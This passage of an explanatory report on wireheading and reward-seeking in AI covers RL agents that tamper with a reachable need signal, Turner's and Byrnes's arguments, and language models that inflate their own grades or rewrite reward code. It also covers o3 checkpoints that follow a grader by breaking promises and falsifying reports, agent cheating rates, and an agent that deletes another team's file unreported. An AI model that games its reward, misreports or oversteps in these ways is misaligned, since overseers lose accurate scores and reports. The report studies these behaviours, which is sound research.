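The reset does not change this, because zero is just another value that the drive can take. An agent that presses at the first step gains the full 0.75. If it then waits ten steps without seeing anything new, while its needs grow by 1/160 a step, each need reaches 0.0625. The next press gains it 3 × 0.0625², or about 0.012, which only makes up for what it lost while its needs were growing.

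An agent that never completes the task gets no task reward, so the most it can earn is 0.75. It earns more by completing the task. The median shortest solution to DoorKey takes 17 steps, which gives a task reward of 0.976, or about 0.83 after discounting with γ = 0.99. The agent also earns reward for the needs it relieves on the way, but this part can be negative if the needs grow fast enough.

To find out whether completing the task always gives a higher return, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task and replayed it with all three needs included. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, the lowest return on any layout was 1.187. Pressing the reset once or twice along the way raised that minimum to 1.462, so the best policy uses the reset briefly and completes the task. In a simplified grid, tampering raised the best possible return by only 0.012 when needs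 grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. An optimal agent would tamper in this grid, but doing so would cause almost no harm.

### What the reset did to learning

The agents learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. Metoyer ran each setting 20 times, each time with a different random seed and for two million training steps. A seed counts as solved if its agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

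Some runs also used advantage normalisation. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than the agent expected, and PPO makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Normalisation rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience so that every batch has the same spread.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
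| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across all of DoorKey, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 seeds, and agents without it solved 71 of the same 80. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

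Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone. With normalisation on, they solved 11 of 20 seeds in DoorKey. Adding the signal, with needs growing at 1/160, raised this to 20, but adding both the signal and the reset lowered it to 1. A designer would therefore have done better with no wellbeing signal than with one the agent could fill by itself. This comparison works only with normalisation on. With it off, agents trained on the task reward alone solved no seeds, so the reset could not lower the number.

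Most of the signal's benefit seems to have come from its rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which the designer had written in as steps towards the goal. Agents learned DoorKey about as fast whether or not their needs grew back. An agent with only the explore need solved 11 of 20 seeds at the need's slowest growth rate and none at a faster one, while an agent with a simple bonus for new views solved 17.

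### Were these agents pursuing the signal?

The agents with the reset ended up with low needs but usually did not finish the task. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and their episodes usually ran close to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 0.694 to 0.722 from the signal after discounting, which is 93 to 96 per cent of the cap. Their total return was less than half that of the best solutions on the same layouts.

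The agents' policies were nearly random, so that result does not show that they chose the signal over the task. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, cannot exceed 1.946 with seven actions, and the medians in the four DoorKey settings were between 1.844 and 1.935. An agent that picks each action equally often presses the reset on 14.3 per cent of steps. With needs growing at 1/160, the trained agents pressed it less often than that, on 6.1 per cent of steps with normalisation on and 9.6 per cent with it off. At 1/40 they pressed it more often, on 27.0 and 18.9 per cent of steps respectively.

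Metoyer did not measure how much reward a fully random agent would collect, but the reward formula gives a minimum. At the slower growth rate, such an agent takes an average of six other actions before its first press, which lowers its reward by about 0.05. The needs that grow back between later presses lower it by a further 0.01 or less. A random agent would therefore collect at least about 0.69, and the trained agents collected 0.694 and 0.710, so two million steps of training may have added almost nothing. At the faster rate, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.55, against 0.701 and 0.722 for the trained agents, so those agents may have learned something useful about the reset.

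An agent that cared only about the signal would press the reset at every step, since the reset was free in these runs and constant pressing would hold the drive at zero and collect exactly 0.75. None of the settings came close to this by the end of training. The closest was early in training, with needs growing at 1/40 and normalisation on. After 200,000 steps, the median agent in that setting pressed on 71 per cent of its steps, but the rate later fell back to 27 per cent.

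The agents' response to the growth rate is evidence that the signal shaped their behavior, but not that they were seeking reward. A small network that receives its own need levels as inputs can learn to press more when they are high without representing reward. Metoyer is also careful about this, and suggests the safer summary that PPO fails to learn the task, its policy stays diffuse, and its rate of pressing adjusts to the growth rate. The experiment shows that a reachable signal can ruin an agent's training even when the agent has no goal of raising it.

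### An untested explanation

Tampering was the best policy for the agents in the previous section, but here the best policy is to complete the task, and the agents earned less than half of what they could have. The cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, but PPO did not find the best policy.

Metoyer suggests why, but notes that the explanation is untested. A near-random agent with a reset already collects most of the signal the cap allows, so it has little left to learn from the signal except when to press. Each press brings an immediate reward, whereas a near-random agent rarely reaches the goal. When PPO rescales the advantages, the frequent rewards for pressing determine the scale applied to the occasional success.

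The training records fit the first part of this. Of 80 agents with the reset in DoorKey, 79 reached the goal at least once, and the median agent first did so after about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach the goal before their success declined. The rest seem to have reached it by luck and not learned from it. The self-depriving rats, by contrast, had learned to press for food and water before they switched to a more rewarding lever.

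The point about scale is less convincing. Once an agent's needs are low, a press earns only 0.012, as noted above, while reaching the goal even halfway through an episode earns 0.55. That reward should stand out in a batch, since only the first press of an episode, worth about 0.75, is of similar size. The runs without normalisation can't show whether scale matters, because agents in those runs failed even when the task reward was their only reward.

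A small bonus that PPO gave the agents for keeping their policies unpredictable may also have contributed. If most actions earn about the same reward, that bonus could keep a policy close to random. Metoyer calls the size of this bonus the most important untested setting. All the experiments used essentially one configuration of one algorithm, so agents trained with a different configuration might learn the task despite the reset.

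The reset was also unusually easy to find. It was one of seven actions and worked from the first step of training, so an agent acting at random would choose it about 90 times in a full DoorKey episode. The warehouse robot's loose wire would be much harder to discover by accident. Metoyer speculates that something similar could happen when developers train a language model partly on its assessment of itself, but these experiments don't test that.

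### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent pressed the reset, in DoorKey with needs growing at 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Seeds solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) | Average success over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 60% |
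| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 82% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – | 90% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore performance on the task in every seed, although agents learned more slowly than they did without a reset. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode on average, so agents could succeed without giving up tampering completely.

Two explanations fit the jump between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press. In the simplified grid, an optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, so PPO may just have followed the incentive. But the penalty also lowers the return from random behaviour. For an agent that presses on one step in seven, the discounted total is about 14 times the penalty for a single press. At 0.01 that total is 0.14, well below the 0.75 that the signal can add at most. At 0.1 it is 1.43, nearly twice that maximum, so the agent has a strong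 reason to stop acting at random. Penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 might distinguish the two explanations, but Metoyer did not test any.

To penalize tampering, a designer has to detect every act of it. That was trivial here because Metoyer had built the reset. The warehouse robot's designer would first have to know about the loose wire, and could then fix it instead.

### Farming without a reset

In DoorKey, agents without a reset farmed the signal despite the cap on total return. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved the grasp need. The cap should make farming pointless, since a robot that drains and recharges its battery under the fall-in-drive rule loses a little return on each cycle.

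With normalisation on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster. No agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer replayed nine agents that had learned to farm at 1/20 and found an average discounted return of −0.94. Even their best unsuccessful episode returned −0.54. The agents kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, so here again they did something that the overall reward discouraged.

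However, dropping and re-grabbing once can be worthwhile. At a rate of 1/20, the best solution Metoyer found did this on 199 of 200 layouts. At that rate, the shortest path to the goal sometimes earned no more than the cap, and relieving the grasp need a second time made up the difference. Looking at a single pick-up is therefore not enough to distinguish a useful repeat from farming.

Farming also depended on the learning algorithm and the task. With normalisation off, none of the agents farmed the capped signal. Metoyer then tried a reward that gave a fixed amount for every pick-up or door change, with no limit. All 20 agents farmed this reward even with normalisation off, making about 297 pick-ups and collecting 77 points per episode. The capped signal could not have given them more than 0.75, however many pick-ups they made. This is the clearest benefit of a cap in these experiments,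 though the uncapped reward differed from the capped one in other ways.

In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, with median peaks of 8 to 28 per episode. Nearly all then stopped, and every agent solved the task. Turning normalisation off everywhere would be a poor way to stop farming, because agents trained on the task reward alone could not learn DoorKey without normalisation, and agents with the reset failed with or without it.

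### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the main rounds of experiments. From the third round on, the prediction files were also fingerprinted so readers could check that nobody had changed them since, although readers have only Metoyer's word for the dates. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed.

Several of the failed predictions concern farming. Metoyer's formula for how tempting farming should be used the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the weight of the signal. By this formula, lowering γ to 0.95 should have nearly eliminated farming, but 7 of 10 agents still farmed, the same number as before. Another hypothesis was that agents start to farm because they find the key before the goal. But when Metoyer started agents in the goal's room early in training, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. Predictions that farming would increase with the size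 of the bonus, and that it would appear in KeyCorridor, also failed. Nobody yet has a good account of when a learner will farm a capped signal.

One failure came from the method of measurement. A rule that counted more than five repeats per episode as farming mislabelled agents that had learned nothing, since a near-random agent will exceed five by accident in a long episode. Metoyer's label "tamperer" has the same problem, because it applies to any agent that pressed the reset at least once per episode. All 80 DoorKey agents with a free reset got the label, but an agent that chose its actions at random would get it too.

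Metoyer expected that with a penalty of 0.1 for tampering, about 17 of 20 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the task. This prediction was too pessimistic, as only 7 kept tampering and all 20 solved the task.

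## Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

The optimal agents discussed earlier are a guide to trained agents only if training on reward tends to produce agents that want reward. Whether it does depends partly on how learning algorithms work, and experiments on language models have begun to test it.

### Reward as a change to the policy

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will not usually come to value reward above other things. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. This differs from reward-seeking as defined above, because an agent could meet Turner's definition through habit, without any belief about reward.

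The argument starts from what reward does inside a policy-gradient algorithm, a family that includes PPO. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest members, the agent takes an action a, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action, R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. R affects the size and sign of the step, but the policy doesn't need to receive R as an input or predict it.

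Turner gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough repetitions the person might care about reward for its own sake. But most of the thoughts that lead to pizza are about pizza, friends and money.

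The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's computations about trash and bins. If the robot later learns that the button produces its reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has no history of choosing actions for the sake of reward.

Turner has narrowed the argument twice. The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner later corrected this as untrue in general, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A 2023 note also limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. The core of the argument still holds after both changes, because the formula still contains no step that turns reward into a goal.

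### Does selection for reward favour agents that want it?

Turner argues that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, even if training keeps the policies that collect the most reward and wanting reward helps an agent collect more. Turner's example is evolution, which selected animals for the number of their descendants but did not produce animals that care about that number above all. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things exactly as much as it favours getting reward.

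This reply works as long as reward and task coincide. When they differ during training, an agent that pursues reward gets more of it than one that does the intended task, so the algorithm discourages doing the task. Large training programmes contain many flawed rewards, so the two often differ. Turner also concedes that a broad mixture of tasks might favour reward as a goal. An interest in reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at one doesn't help with the other.

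Textbook theorems seem to support the objection more directly, since they guarantee that certain algorithms reach the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each state's estimated value and repeatedly passes those values back to neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world would bring enormous reward, its value eventually spreads back to the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner answers that the theorems assume an agent that has, in effect, tried everything. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so designers don't build agents that explore that way.

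### Agents that plan

Turner's argument covers agents without a model of the world, but an agent that can plan is more likely to discover how its reward works. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers an agent that learns to predict the effects of its actions and the reward that will follow. It cannot run the real reward function on a hypothetical plan, so it has to judge the plan by the values it has learned so far, which Byrnes calls its desires. A separate learning rule changes these desires whenever a reward differs from the prediction.

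The system as a whole is built to maximise reward, but the part that plans tries to get whatever it currently desires. It evaluates wireheading by those desires, and a world with a high reward signal but no friends or food may score badly. Almost everyone seems to have what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, which is a wish for more reward when other things are equal, but the strong form, in which the agent cares about nothing else, seems to be very rare.

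Whether an agent develops such a drive depends on how the learning rule assigns credit. Byrnes lists several considerations:

- Credit may go mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself comes too late.
- The rule changes desires only when a prediction fails. A child learns that sweets bring reward. An adult who learns that certain brain signals also predict that reward does not start to crave the signals, because the sweets already predict it and no error remains to learn from.
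- The rule may favour predictors that are simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas such as "my reward function".

Second, Panlilio's rats showed a blocking effect, in which an established cue for cocaine prevented them from learning about a new one. This gives Byrnes's argument some experimental support, at least for simple cues.

An agent with no interest in reward could still have a reason to seize the machinery that produces it. Byrnes writes that a robot might or might not want to grab a remote control that delivers its reward. An agent that understands the learning rule may also want to disable it, much as a parent would resist a brain process that was slowly ending their love for their children. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's similar remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values.

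### What would the battery robot need to learn?

The warehouse robot could come to press on its gauge's loose wire through experience or through understanding, and the two need different conditions.

Take experience first, and suppose that the robot does not plan. It presses on the wire with probability p and otherwise drives to the dock. In the earlier example, pressing earned 0.64 and charging earned 0.60. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of pressing, REINFORCE changes it on average by

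α × p(1 − p) × (0.64 − 0.60)

per decision. At p = 0.5, this is 0.01α. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.00004α, so learning is some 250 times slower. At p = 0 nothing happens, however much the wire would pay. The robot therefore has to press by accident during training, probably many times, before it acquires the habit. Even then, it would not be planning to reset its gauge.

A robot that plans may not need any such accident. It needs a model of the world in which pressing on the wire raises the reading, which it could learn from one jolt on a bumpy floor or from a wiring diagram. It also has to judge that outcome to be good. Suppose it scores a future as w × reading + (1 − w) × charge, and estimates the charge separately, for instance from the distance it has driven. The reading and the charge were always equal in training, so the rewards fit every value of w equally well.

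Now the battery is at 20 per cent. Pressing on the wire would give a reading of 0.9 but leave the charge at 0.2, for a score of 0.2 + 0.7w. Charging would bring both to 0.9 but take three steps longer, so with γ at 0.9 it scores 0.9 × 0.9³, or about 0.66. The robot presses only if w is above about 0.65. With w at 0.5, it has a mild liking for high readings, much like Byrnes's weak wireheading drive, but still drives to the dock.

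This example shows a limit of Turner's argument when the signal measures wellbeing. Turner expects an agent to value some part of the world that accompanied reward in the past before it could come to value reward itself. For the warehouse robot, the gauge reading is one of those things. A robot that wants a high reading does not want reward itself. It would not rewrite its reward program, because that would leave the reading low, but it will press on the wire. If the gauge is its only source of information about the battery, it cannot estimate the charge separately, so w is effectively 1. Byrnes's point about simple functions of the senses also suggests a high w.

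A robot that values charge or delivered parcels has a better reason to refuse the wire. If it understands its own training, it can foresee that the reward from the wire would train it to press wires and neglect parcels. Turner thinks this reasoning holds for most goals and explains why people usually do not wirehead.

### Accidents and prior knowledge

The most direct reply to Turner is that an agent may hit its reward button by chance while exploring, and learning will then make it hit the button again, whatever it was thinking about. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. This advice is sensible when the exploit is distant or well hidden, but it helps little when the exploit is one of a few ordinary actions, as it was for Metoyer's learner, which failed at its task without any incentive to fail.

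Another reply is that some agents already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. By then, a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. If it predicts what its grader will score highly and is rewarded for acting on that prediction, it may make such predictions more often. The trash-collecting robot has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen in this way. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed agents that already know about reward, and he has since accepted that this knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

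Training a model on text can change its behaviour without any reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a tendency of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to hack rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations of hacking, but training on them could raise or lower how often models hacked. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. If the result holds up, some behaviour that seems to be learned from reward may come from training on text about similar systems.

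A model that understands training may also pursue reward as a means to another goal. If it expects training to change its goals when it scores poorly, it has a reason to score well even if it doesn't value the score itself. This is compatible with Turner's argument that reward need not become a goal, because the model's goal here is something other than reward.

### Language models that grade themselves

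*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, combines a formal condition for wireheading with an experiment. The formal part considers an agent whose reward depends on what the system observes, not on the true state of the world. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Africa and Ting make three assumptions:

- One action, the wireheading action, always produces an observed reward of 1.
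- No honest action has an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

An agent that always wireheads gets 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), the highest return possible. An agent that first does a step of honest work gets at most r for that step, and at most γ/(1 − γ) for everything afterwards. The difference is therefore at least

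[1 + γ/(1 − γ)] − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

If honest work earns at most 0.95, wireheading earns at least 0.05 more in every state, whatever the discount factor, so the optimal agent always wireheads.

The proof is correct, but its assumptions exclude some of the cases in this report. Under the fall-in-drive reward, a robot that has just wireheaded by resetting its gauge gets no reward for resetting it again. Under the points rule, a robot that neglects its battery eventually stops and can no longer take the wireheading action.

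Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An external score measured accuracy on each task. For summaries this was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

Each model trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, cycling through 100 examples, under three conditions. In Control, the model only answered, and the external score was its reward. In Honest, it answered and then graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In Selfgrade, the prompt and task were the same as in Honest, but the model's own grade was the reward.

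The clearest results come from Llama on summaries. In Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

| Task | Inflation in Selfgrade | Inflation in Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | About 0.92 | About 0.55 |
| Film reviews | About 0.20 | Near zero or negative |

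Inflation in Honest was also near zero or negative on arithmetic. The comparison between Selfgrade and Honest matters most because they differ only in whether the grade sets the reward. On summaries, inflation differs by about 0.37 between the two, so control of the reward accounts for less than half of the headline figure. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence. Part of it may come from the scale, since a good summary can get a low ROUGE score by using different words from the reference, and a model that gives a decent summary 0.7 is not necessarily overrating it.

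The low accuracy in Selfgrade also needs careful interpretation, because correct answers earned no reward in that condition and training therefore did not favor them. If the average of recent grades is 0.7 and the model gives itself 0.9, REINFORCE makes both the high grade and the summary before it more likely, even if the summary was bad. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat task success and inflated grades as two sources of reward, but only the grade was rewarded. More likely, Mistral could already add single digits and training did little to disturb this ability.

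The experiment shows that a language model can learn to raise a signal it controls within a few hundred rounds, but it gives no evidence that the model wanted to. The prompt did not distinguish Selfgrade from Honest, so the models were not responding to being told that their grades counted. The difference came from the training updates, as Turner's account of reward would predict. The exploit was also very easy to find, because the model already had to give a grade and only needed to give a higher one.

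Changing the code that computes a reward is a larger step. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2024, in what Anthropic presented as a controlled test of whether gaming a task could, in principle, develop into more concerning behaviour. After training on tasks that rewarded milder forms of gaming, models did rewrite their own reward code, though very rarely. This showed that gaming could lead to tampering. Those models are now old, so the rarity of their tampering is weak evidence about current ones.

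### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

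A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to please its users behave alike whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They wrote fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. Then they trained a copy of the model on the documents, so that it absorbed the claims as background knowledge. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is a feature such as double quotation marks, the measure is

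rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't − rate of f when their preferences are reversed.

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each authority wanted and never showed a model acting on those wishes, because the model might have copied the behaviour.

The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such statements as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. The researchers used two authorities because, in early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

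They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

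Across 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader over users, leadership and European law rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two of the other tests that the researchers examined closely.

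They then replaced style with honesty. To get a coding task, the model first has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
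| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both columns, even when this made it more honest than its leadership supposedly wanted. When it believed the grader rewarded dishonesty, it broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, about as often as before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the promise-breaking. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

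Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

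The method was less reliable on a model that the researchers had trained to please users. On three of four tests, this model appeared to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because the training had not fully worked. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get consistent results, so a small gap in another model could mean that the method had failed.

### What kind of wanting is this?

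The o3 results meet this report's definition of reward-seeking. The trained copies changed their behaviour because of a belief about the grader, though nobody had rewarded them for acting on it. This is strong evidence against the view that trained models only repeat what once earned reward. However, the evidence comes from one training run of a model that is no longer current, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints had not yet gone through the safety training that precedes a release.

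Turner's claim was about agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake, and this result does not refute it. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. One of their documents presents the grader's preferred style as a mark of expertise in Python, so a model might follow the grader because it wants to write good code. This could explain some of the style results, but it fits the promise-breaking poorly and does not explain why the preference grew during training.

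The models' reasoning doesn't settle whether they want reward. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, getting reward without doing the task, but the researchers picked the example because it was striking. OpenAI had found earlier that by the end of this kind of training, the model sometimes reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers could not tell whether it thought it was in training. A researcher who worked on the o3 checkpoints rejects the common reading that they simply sought reward within each episode, and writes in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

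Evidence from inside newer models points in a similar direction. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are not, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which shows that it was using the representation. But an agent can use knowledge of its grader without having the grader's approval as its final goal, just as a student can study the marking scheme to become a doctor. The next section discusses tests in which models choose inputs optimised to score highly on their own measured preferences, where a model's choices may likewise not reveal its final goal.

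None of these models tampered with the reward mechanism, either. When a model writes single quotation marks to get a higher score, the grader is still scoring what the model wrote. Wireheading would require the model to change the score directly. Højmark and colleagues think that a reward-seeker might eventually try this, but their experiments gave the models no opportunity to do so.

We could give the warehouse robot a similar test if it could learn from documents. One copy would learn that its reward comes from the battery gauge, and another that it comes from a sealed meter inside the battery. Pressing on the loose wire would raise the gauge's reading in both cases. A robot that wants reward should press on the wire only in the first case. One that wants a high reading should press in both, and one that wants charge should press in neither.

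### Why cheating is weak evidence

Language models working as agents still cheat at tasks, some far more often than others. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, this share was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

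Such figures depend on how each evaluator defines and detects cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts actions that go outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it uses can miss cases. As recently as June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its highest cheating rate yet for a public model on one of its test setups, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much to show how far OpenAI's models have improved since then.

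An agent could do many of these things without any interest in reward. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion would look the same whether the agent expected a good score, pursued the literal request without caring about anything else, or repeated a habit from training, where deleting large files had worked.

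*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, states that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever considering how its work is scored. Many different kinds of cheating are better evidence of reward-seeking, since a single habit is unlikely to produce them all. This fits the large gap found in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b.

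A low rate of cheating is just as hard to interpret. If a model cares only about its score and believes that graders now punish cheating, it will rarely cheat where it expects a grader to look. A warehouse robot that never touched the wire in tests might value its charge, or it might have learned that engineers deduct points for touching the wire.

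## What happens when a language model's measured wellbeing is optimised?

The language models that graded themselves could raise their signal only by writing a higher grade. Researchers have since measured a broader signal, functional wellbeing, and raised it by searching for inputs that increase it, altering models' internal states, and retraining models. In most of these experiments a person optimises the signal, like the engineer who recalibrates the robot's gauge. The few that let the model decide whether to raise the signal are the most relevant to wireheading.

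### How researchers measure functional wellbeing

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, base their main measure on forced choices. A model compares two experiences, such as helping a user write about getting into medical school and helping a user fabricate an insurance claim, and has to pick one. After many such pairs, the researchers fit a utility to each experience. This is a number, chosen so that the model tends to pick the experience with the higher one. In one standard version of the method, the chance of picking A over B is

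1/(1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)),

so an experience whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time.

This formula uses only the difference between the utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would not change the predicted choices. Pairwise choices can therefore rank experiences but cannot show whether any of them is good or bad. Showing that requires a zero point, below which a model treats an experience as negative. The researchers checked the zero point against behaviour by giving models a tool that ends the conversation. Models used it more often in conversations with very low utility, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

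Models also rated their own happiness, calmness and similar states from 1 to 7. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, lists three main measures: utilities from comparing experiences, utilities from decisions, and self-reports. The correlations between these measures rise with model size, which would not happen if models were randomly mimicking human feeling. But the agreement doesn't show what the measures are measuring, because larger models are more consistent in many ways, including in how they play a role.

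The utilities for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro range from +2.30 for a user's happy personal news to −1.63 for attempts to jailbreak the model, meaning to trick it into breaking its rules. Coding scores +0.70, tedious work −0.33, and a conversation with a user in crisis −1.34. Jailbreak attempts score lower than the crisis conversation, possibly because developers train models heavily to refuse jailbreaks.

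Ren and colleagues also rank models by the share of 500 realistic conversations that are not confidently negative. Grok 4.2 had the highest share among the leading models they tested and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest. In every family, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one. Ren attributes this to larger models registering rudeness and tedium more acutely (*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, Gioino, 2026). If so, a developer could improve the score by deploying a model that notices less, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

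### Making a euphoric

Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs that scored as high as possible, which they call euphorics. These can be texts, images or soft prompts (lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words). The researchers used reinforcement learning to produce the texts. One text, for the open model Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose a text like this over saving a human life.

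For images, the search starts with 256 by 256 pixels of random noise. At each step, the researchers calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's preference score, then adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the score for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, which reads both images and text, began at about −2. It passed the score of the best natural image after about 75 steps and had levelled off near +4.5 by the end of the 500-step search.

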